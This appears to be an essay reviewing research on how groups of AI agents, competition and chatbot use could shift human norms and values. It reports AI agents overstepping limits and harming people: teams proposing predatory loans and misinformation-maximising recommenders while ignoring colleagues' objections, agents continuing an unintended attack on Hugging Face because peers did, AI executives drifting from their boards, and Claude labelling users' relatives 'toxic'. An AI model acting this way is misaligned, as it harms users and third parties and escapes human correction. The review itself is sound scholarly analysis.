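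They also added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. On the gender question, 35 of them changed the opinion of a group of 50 Gemma agents, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents had left. On the energy question, even 225 had no lasting effect. In some cases, it took fewer stubborn agents than 10% of the group's size. Agents respond to the majority they see, so a few very active accounts could have the same effect as many quiet ones. Stubborn agents can also reverse a change. In the illustrative group above, the equations imply that it takes 15 stubborn agents to push 50 others away from their default opinion, but only 6 to bring them back.

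In this study, an agent is "aligned" if it follows its own model's default opinion, and a group is "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite one, regardless of which opinion is right. A group that gave up a prejudiced default for a tolerant majority view would count as misaligned, and so would tea-leaning agents that ended up supporting coffee. The study does show that one model's answer may be a poor guide to what many copies of it will support. It is less clear how strong the effect would be in realistic discussions, because a bare list of other agents' opinions gives an agent little to go on except the majority, and the researchers had turned the commercial models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to a minimum.

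### Teams that divide up the work

Agents at work usually have a task and divide the labour. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same LLM. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They designed 12 tasks in which profit conflicts with good conduct. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two were software jobs: a news recommender for a site where misinformation draws more views, and a policy for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

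Each result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the consulting jobs, an LLM scored ethics against the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. For the software jobs, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the recommender selected, or how many sepsis cases the policy missed.

Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than a single agent. In one task that Shen and colleagues describe in a summary on Anthropic's blog, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers because it identified this as predatory lending, and it suggested a financial health programme instead. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.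 It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

Single agents refused more jobs outright, and these refusals received perfect ethics scores. But when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, about 78% of the gap in the consulting jobs remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also gave the single agents a higher average (0.72 against 0.38).

The transcripts suggest two causes. Team members asked only for a web search or a revenue forecast usually considered only that task, whereas a single agent had to consider the whole job. Also, when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that had raised them. In one software run, an agent that had built a fairly balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. The agents' training had not changed, but the way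 the team worked kept some of their objections from affecting the final product.

The gap depends heavily on the LLM. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis job, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news job. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, although one of them scored low on ethics even when working alone, and the other struggled to send emails in the right format. Since Shen and colleagues chose jobs where ethics and profit conflict, their results don't measure how often teams behave worse in ordinary work.

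### Agents in the open

Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to watch agents on Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit meant only for AI agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and they adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers eight months, over 4 million posts and about 185,000 active agents, and reports many of the statistical patterns found in human communities.

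These patterns are hard to interpret. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges a debate over whether all the accounts belong to agents and how far people are involved, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) urges caution in interpreting such a new and fast-moving platform. Even if agents wrote every post, they may be reproducing the habits of human forums rather than developing norms by interacting, because LLMs have learned from a great deal of human conversation. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations in experiments such as Ashery and colleagues', because they control what each agent has seen.

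A more serious case is the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents recognised the attack as unintended but carried on. One agent's reasoning included the words "peers doing it". This looks like the conformity in De Marzo and colleagues' simulations, though the same agent also noted that its task was impossible, and it might have carried on alone.

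### How could agents' conventions reach people?

The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats experiments that involve only AI agents as a source of hypotheses about groups of humans and AI agents, which researchers then have to test with people. It also points out that a habit one person keeps after interacting with an agent becomes a stable norm only if others come to expect it and repeatedly reinforce it.

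People and agents influence one another most directly when they talk in the same groups. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents described an abstract figure in writing over 40 rounds. In each round, participants saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. When one participant in eight was an agent, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in groups of people only, and the agents tended to adapt to the people. When a third were agents, similarity fell by 23%. When three quarters were agents, the group agreed again, but largely in the agents' terms. In the groups with few agents, 80% of descriptions compared the figure to something familiar, such as a "rabbit", but in those with many agents, only 5% did, and words like "triangle" were used instead.

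The agents influenced the groups partly because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, rather like the stubborn agents in De Marzo and colleagues' simulations. People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AI, but gradually adopted it as it became common in the group.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less striking result from pairs. One partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out of a grid. Over 50 turns, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for human pairs and from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 agents. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. They did somewhat better when the researchers instructed GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions, but still much worse than human pairs.

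Much of this may be because Chen and colleagues' participants only had to produce similar descriptions, while Jones and colleagues' participants had to understand each other. People may easily pick up agents' wording without seeing things the way the agents describe them. If so, a habit such as replying within the hour could pass from agents to people more easily than a value such as achievement.

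AI agents can also influence people by advising them. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with either one agent or several. Several agents that shared a position created more social pressure and changed people's opinions more than one agent did. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people may conform because they assume the others are right or because they want acceptance. The first reason seems especially relevant to AI, because people may see agents as expert advisers. But if the agents agree only because they have followed one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

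People also ask LLMs how to treat each other. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* cites an analysis in which about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages sought personal advice or help with decisions about other people. Cooperation depends partly on reputation, so an LLM's judgement of who behaved well could influence whom people trust. A convention among agents could affect human cooperation if it changed those judgements, but none of the experiments above tested whether it does.

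Finally, agents may negotiate or make arrangements for people. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes competing reservation agents that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system achieves its objective, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables. If this became normal, diners might stop thinking of a booking as a promise, which would be a change in a human norm. So far, the scenario is only a thought experiment.

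Researchers have separately tested whether agents form conventions, whether people adopt agents' wording, and whether several agents can shift an opinion. None of the experiments with people measured values or tracked whether a convention formed by a group of agents spread into people's lives.

### Testing populations as well as models

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups as well as in single models. Some of these tests could be fairly easy to run. De Marzo and colleagues can estimate β and h from how individual agents respond to majorities of different sizes, and then calculate whether a group could get stuck. Flint and colleagues' method also needs only single agents' answers, which a computer can use to simulate a group of any size. Both methods assume that all the agents run on one LLM and interact in very simple ways. To test a team with real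 tasks, the developer has to run the whole team, and repeat the test when the LLM changes, as the difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 shows.

Trivedi and colleagues would go further. They call for tests in which the other parties adapt, because customers, institutions and rival systems react to the system being measured, while an ordinary benchmark doesn't. Großmann similarly wants assessments to cover the effects on human institutions and to continue after deployment. By his argument, a group that passes a laboratory test may still cause trouble outside the laboratory.

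Tests that include people would be the most informative about norms and could also help developers choose better designs. When Chen and colleagues told agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, the groups agreed just as well, and the agents had less influence over the ideas behind the shared description. The mix of people and agents also matters, because a trial with one agent among eight participants would have looked reassuring, but not a trial in which one in three participants was an agent.

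## Can competition change a society's values when every system obeys?

A developer who finds that AI agents behave badly as a group can redesign them, but a rival may gain by keeping the old design. Suppose one accountancy firm in the invented town lets its office agent answer clients within a minute. Its rivals dislike this, because their staff would have to approve messages all evening, but they lose clients until they do the same. After a few years, everybody expects an answer within a minute, and a person who takes a day seems rude. Every agent obeyed its firm and no firm set out to create the new norm, but the result would have been much the same whichever firm started.

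### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes processes that tend towards the same outcome no matter which agents carry out the steps. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

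His main example is a story about a "production web". Competing software companies sell assistants that help managers make more profitable decisions. The assistants soon manage staff directly, and companies that don't use them fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another because they strike deals faster than companies run by people. The automated companies replace their workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell goods very cheaply. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and the low prices make it hard to prove harm to consumers. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

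Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure keeps removing slow producers, whoever they are. Critch therefore wants to reduce that pressure as well as give each AI system strong preferences against marginalising people.

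An author can give any number of stories the same ending. A reader who admired the post objected in a later review that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may revolt. But a change in norms requires much less than extinction does, and for the accountancy firms, ordinary competition for clients was enough.

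### Would an aligned company go along with it?

In the discussion under the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked at what point the companies stop serving their shareholders, and why. Competition may force a company to automate and invest heavily, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. An AI chief executive aligned with the shareholders would warn the board and look for an agreement with other companies rather than use up the air the shareholders breathe. On this view, the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he published after reading Critch's, describes a similar course of events that might happen if alignment turns out to be hard.

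Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control of an obedient AI executive. At first, the executive checks its decisions with the board. This takes time, and companies that skip it move faster, so the board tells the executive to stop checking. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they fail to negotiate an agreement. Critch also regards alignment as a matter of degree. If each of a million steps preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, and nobody corrected the losses, practically nothing would be left at the end.

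Christiano and Critch disagree partly about the meaning of "aligned". Christiano calls an executive misaligned if it keeps the board content with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. Critch calls the same executive highly but imperfectly aligned. The executive obeys the board, but whether it does what the board "intends" depends on whether instructions that the board gives under pressure and regrets count as intended.

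They also disagree about how much a company or country would lose by continuing to serve human ends. Christiano thinks it would lose very little. He considers a group that reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on its people, while most of the economy reinvests 99%. He estimates that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is simply proportional to the reinvested share, the loss is closer to a third, and the group still ends up thousands of times richer. Critch thinks the disadvantage matters more early on, because a slightly more ruthless business culture could overtake its rivals in steps too small to alarm anyone into negotiating.

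Another participant replied that a handful of major powers could force a slowdown and would have every reason to prevent their own destruction. This is a good reply to a scenario about extinction but a weaker one to a scenario about values, because governments negotiate over nuclear weapons but rarely over social norms such as how soon people should answer messages.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. It suggests that people could permanently lose influence over all three, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

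Kulveit and colleagues' first premise is that these societal systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. Their second is that the systems do this because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and because the systems depend on human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly pay people to make things for people. Governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

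The third premise is that replacing people with AI weakens both kinds of influence. Workers gain little by striking if AI can do their jobs, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil-funded states, which can often ignore their citizens.

According to the fourth premise, AI will also pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively. The fifth is that a loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby governments and advertise to the public. Even a remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people come to rely on it even though it no longer needs them.

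The last premise is that people would eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, a loss that income statistics would not show.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Culture matters most for collective value change because it includes the values themselves. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, somewhat like genes. Recipes, money and methods of settling quarrels spread largely because they help people, while other ideas spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or by coercion. But all of them have so far needed people to learn them, live by them and pass them on.

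Ideas have needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful they can become. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep finding converts or die out, and a community with ruinous customs tends to lose out to its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is crude. An idea can make people miserable for centuries if enough of them survive to teach it to their children.

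AI can now do each part of the hosts' work. It can write stories and essays, pass on ideas in conversation and select what people see. Ideas that AI systems understand and reproduce easily may then spread whether or not they are good for people. AI may also speed up the competition. People have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda, a kind of caution that Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies". If somebody uses AI to generate thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keep the most persuasive, people will have less time to develop antibodies.

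A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the old limit would fail. Suppose that people pass on a harmful idea only 90% as often as a harmless rival, because it wears out its hosts, but that AI systems pass it on 130% as often. If AI systems do a share a of all the passing on, then in each round the harmful idea grows, relative to its rival, by a factor of

0.9(1 − a) + 1.3a = 0.9 + 0.4a

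The harmful idea spreads faster than its rival when a is above 25%. After 20 rounds, the ratio of the harmful idea to its rival falls to 29% of its starting value if a is 10%, but more than triples if a is 40%. The calculation assumes that AI systems favour different ideas from people. If developers trained the systems to match people's judgements so closely that they passed on the harmful idea only 90% as often as its rival, as people do, its share would fall whatever the value of a.

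Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example of an idea suited to AI. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But people were still doing most of the selecting, since Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, and developers now usually modify their products to suppress it.

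Also, the limit fails completely only if AI systems can keep running without the people whom an idea harms. People and their companies now pay for the computers, so AI systems spreading an ideology that ruined those people would eventually lose their servers. The most extreme cultural scenario therefore depends on the economic one. Milder harm could happen without it, because people often keep paying for things that are bad for them.

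In the milder cultural scenario, human culture flourishes but loses its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and share it more widely, while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. People might produce more art than ever while AI systems produced most of what everyone read and watched. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this is obviously bad in itself, but people would find it harder to steer their culture away from harmful ideas. They also acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, so it is hard to say when a culture has stopped serving people.

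### A successor to print and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered, and rejects the idea that the models are agents. A large model summarises a vast amount of text, much as a market price summarises a vast number of production decisions. When somebody asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter, they indirectly draw on thousands of earlier applicants. On this account, people invent new beliefs and values, and cultural technologies transmit and organise them.

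If Farrell and colleagues are right, AI isn't close to replacing people in every cultural role. But it could still change values a great deal, because a technology can give some values an advantage over others without inventing them. Markets and bureaucracies have no wishes of their own, yet they were central to the social transformations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The sociologist Max Weber feared that they would make life uniform, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of living.

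In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues acknowledged that future systems might be more like agents. Since then, AI agents have gotten their own discussion site. In experiments by Ashery and colleagues, groups of agents settled on conventions that nobody had chosen for them, such as a shared letter of the alphabet. This suggests that interaction between models can produce some cultural novelty, though such conventions are far from new values.

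### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to be important but not unprecedented. By their definition, even electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They distinguish the invention of a method, its use in products and the spread of those products, each of which happens at its own pace. In slides on the argument, Narayanan gives LLMs as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product built on one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, organisations and regulations change so slowly that adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. According to a course summary by Aalborg University, they also think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

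Slow adoption would challenge the premise that AI will replace people. If courts, hospitals and ministries adopt AI slowly and leave people in charge, they will still depend on people, who will continue to steer them. A delay would also give society time to develop defenses. But a delay of decades doesn't refute a hypothesis about gradual change, and Kulveit and colleagues explicitly say that their scenario doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

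Everyday culture also has fewer of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere. People can chat with a companion app or have an assistant write a letter without the kind of approval a hospital needs for a diagnostic system. ChatGPT's rapid growth shows how quickly people can adopt such a product. A normal technology can still change values, as contraception and the smartphone did. A legal review on Jotwell notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and job losses.

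### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that people would resist. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they treat society as a set of interacting systems and so overlook groups that have conflicting interests and organise to defend them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already used strikes to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

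Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results. In Critch's story, however, countries with strict rules eventually fall behind or abandon those rules, so differences between countries protect people only if those differences can survive economic competition.

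Jedlička's title refers to a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of a breakthrough in AI, whether or not the breakthrough comes. People who believe AI is about to transform everything may restrict it, rush to build it or fight over it. People frightened by a forecast of disempowerment could therefore prevent it, which would make the forecast wrong.

Jedlička is right that the scenario pays little attention to organised conflict, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies enriched by AI could influence both governments and public opinion, that people who refuse to use AI would lose out to those who use it, and that AI-assisted policing could stop protests before they had any effect. These are reasons why resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would. Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed either, and he concedes that machine-breaking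 often had only a short-lived direct impact, that current protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also thinks society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

People may find a change in values especially hard to resist because, unlike the loss of a job, it can go unnoticed. The accountants' clients, for example, may never notice that their idea of politeness has changed. Jedlička cites research on reactance, the urge to push back when something threatens one's freedom, but he also expects some people to become attached to AI companions and oppose restrictions on them.

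### What would count against the argument?

Several of the premises are empirical, at least in part, and evidence could weaken them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Societal systems serve people partly because they need them | Governments and companies continue to serve people long after they stop needing their work or taxes |
| Replacing people weakens their influence | Workers, voters and consumers still get their way where AI does most of the work |
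| AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively | Businesses run largely by AI do no more harm than similar ones run by people |
| A loss of influence spreads from one system to another | States or public opinion regularly correct such losses before they spread |
| AI selects different ideas from people | The same ideas succeed whether AI systems or people pass them on |

Oil states provide a partial test of the first claim, and the evidence is mixed. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remained a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen to a state that didn't need its citizens' work or taxes.

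Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry to illustrate how harm spreads between systems. The industry spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. Many governments eventually corrected this by restricting advertising and smoking in public places, but it took a very long time, and at every stage the industry's opponents included voters, doctors and officials whom nobody could replace with software.

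Data on employment and wages can help show whether AI is replacing people, but they don't fully capture how much influence people have. People can lose work but keep their votes, or keep their jobs while AI makes more of the decisions. Evidence alone can't settle whether societies serve people well today, or whether a rich population with little influence has suffered a catastrophe, because these are partly questions about what is valuable.

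### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest starting with better measurements. Statisticians could report AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. For culture, researchers could measure how much popular content humans create and how common and deep relationships with AI have become. For politics, they could track the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them. Kulveit and colleagues also want developers to test whether AI models can affect people emotionally, write persuasively and create new ideologies.

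Some of these measures could miss a loss of influence. If people wrote every article but an AI ranker determined which ones anybody saw, the human share of content would still be 100%. None of the measures tracks values directly, so researchers would also need to survey people's priorities repeatedly. Farrell and colleagues cite finance as a warning. Before 2008, central banks concentrated on a few key variables and paid little attention to the instability building up in the housing market.

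To protect human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important fields. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. Following each rule means giving up some of AI's benefits, so companies have a reason to evade it and countries have a reason not to adopt it. The rules would therefore need international coordination, which raises the same bargaining problem as in Critch's story.

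They also propose strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Delegates might help people keep up with automated institutions, but they could also give people another reason to stop taking part themselves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that more direct voting would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture, because people would vote according to their altered preferences.

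Farrell and colleagues observe that earlier cultural and social technologies acquired institutions that tempered their effects, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for finance. These institutions took sustained effort to build and needed continual revision. The town's accountants could make a modest start by agreeing that their agents won't answer routine messages after six. Each firm could then give its staff their evenings back without losing clients to the others, but a new firm could undermine the agreement by promising to answer within a minute.

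## Is AI use already changing how people judge, write and speak?

A conversation with a chatbot may affect someone within minutes, while competition between firms might take years to change a norm. Researchers have measured people's values, moral judgements and political opinions straight after conversations with chatbots. They have also searched years of text and recorded speech for signs that people have started to write and talk like chatbots.

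### Value priorities after one conversation

Rahman and colleagues tested whether chatbots shift people's value priorities even when the chatbots haven't been told to persuade. They asked 200 adults in the United States to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each of which set personal interests against ties to other people. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. After writing each piece of advice, participants read 19 short portraits of people with different values and rated how much they resembled each person on a scale from 1 to 6.

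Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. 150 participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to make recommendations or argue for any values. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

Some people give everything a high rating, so Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They then calculated a person's focus on personal rather than social values as

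(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

A score above zero means that personal values weigh more. All four groups started below zero, and the three chatbot groups were above it after the conversations. Relative to the control group, scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These increases equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about the usual effect of exercises that openly ask people to think about particular values.

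Nearly all of the rise came from self-enhancement (power and achievement). Participants' unadjusted ratings of self-transcendence (concern for others) fell by 0.2 points at most, so other people's welfare lost relative weight mainly because power and achievement gained weight.

By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference from the control group had disappeared. If the effect always fades this fast, repeated conversations won't add up to a lasting change, as they could if it faded more slowly. The effect would matter mostly for decisions people make during a conversation or just after it.

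The cause of the shift is less clear. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so extra time to think may explain part of it. Rahman and colleagues suspect the models lean towards the individualistic values of wealthy Western countries, as earlier tests of their output suggest, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The participants were also advising strangers, and people may respond differently when the dilemma is their own.

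Rahman and colleagues also checked for convergence within the groups. A person's value profile has a direction (which values outrank which) and a magnitude (how strongly the person favours some over others). By the third dilemma, the spread in magnitude within the chatbot groups had fallen by 39% of its original size, relative to the change in the control group. Directions had not detectably converged. Right after the conversations, they had become slightly more varied relative to the control group (p = 0.04), but one such result among many comparisons could easily be chance. With 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate convergence.

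The written advice followed a similar pattern. Participants reused words and ideas from their own chatbot's replies more than they echoed the same model's replies to other people about the same dilemma. This shift was common across participants, but their advice didn't become detectably more alike, because each conversation had developed differently.

### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect on moral judgments that was still present two weeks later, but the researchers had instructed their chatbot to change people's minds. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight dubious acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. Participants rated how immoral each act was on a scale from 1 to 9,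 talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to influence the rating. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. The ratings of the four control acts stayed close to 5.5 throughout.

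However, this design makes it hard to separate persuasion from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is about 6, but she is in a bad mood on the first day and rates him 8. When researchers ask again, she will probably give a number nearer 6 whether or not she has talked to the chatbot. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, successful persuasion and regression to the mean would look the same.

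Teng and colleagues' main comparison doesn't remove the problem. Their index for the persuaded acts counts any movement in the direction the chatbot argued for as positive, so regression to the mean from both ends of the scale raises it. For the control acts, the index counts increases as positive and decreases as negative, so regression from the two ends tends to cancel out.

Teng and colleagues report a better check in the paper's supplement. They divided the control acts into those with first ratings above and below 5 and compared each set with the persuaded acts that had started on the same side. Within the first session, the persuaded ratings moved and the matching control ratings didn't, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect. (For leniency, the difference was only just significant, at p = 0.045.) Two weeks later, the control acts with high first ratings had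 also fallen, as regression predicts, while the persuaded ones had stayed about where they were after the first session. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets shrank. Measuring how much of the effect survived would require comparing the whole change from first rating to last in both sets, and they don't report that test.

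The follow-up was also small. Only 47 people returned after two weeks, and only 26 of them had rated any act the chatbot discussed with them low enough for it to argue for strictness. The control conversations had nothing to do with morality, so they can't rule out that five minutes of thinking about an act moderated people's ratings, whatever the chatbot argued. Researchers could solve both this problem and the regression problem by randomly choosing which way the chatbot argues.

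The title also overstates what the experiment measured. In Schwartz's terms, a rating of one manager's conduct is an attitude rather than a value, and someone can become more lenient about nepotism without valuing fairness any less. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently, which suggests that the effect was narrow.

The two experiments measured different things, so they don't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts while incidental influence fades. Teng and colleagues asked again about the same eight acts, which participants may have remembered discussing, while Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after an unrelated dilemma. Shifts in value priorities can also last longer than a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen benevolence, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks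 later.

### How persuasive is AI compared with people?

The evidence for deliberate persuasion is much stronger for political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

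The human persuaders included ordinary people, the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 took part in a second experiment after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

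| Persuader | Shift in agreement relative to control (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Top tournament entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the persuader group. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so AI's advantage extends to behaviour.

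The AI seems to win by supplying more information rather than by understanding people better. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A developer who wanted a less persuasive chatbot could therefore start by making its answers shorter.

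These ratings again measured attitudes to particular policies, and participants gave the second one as soon as the conversation ended. The effect on a whole population also depends on who is doing the persuading. Rival parties with equally good AI might largely cancel each other out, as rival advertisers do now, whereas a single company whose chatbot favoured one side could move opinion towards that side. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that such contests could come to depend on access to the best AI rather than on who has the better case.

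### Handing judgements over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai to see what people bring to a chatbot by themselves, rather than what researchers ask them to talk about in experiments. Two of the paper's four researchers work at Anthropic, which runs the site.

The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could give the person false beliefs, for instance that the forest is only scrubland. It could also distort their value judgement by pressing them to put economic needs above nature when they would otherwise have put nature first. Or it could write a public comment for them that misstates what they think. Of the three, distorting someone's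 value judgement comes closest to changing their values.

A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. The users seem to have sent these messages unchanged. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

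This study mostly measures risk, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody valued beforehand or did afterwards. The cases of actual harm that Sharma and colleagues describe involve false beliefs and messages people regretted sending, rather than altered value judgements. The study also had no human comparison, so we don't know whether Claude calls people's partners toxic more readily than their friends do.

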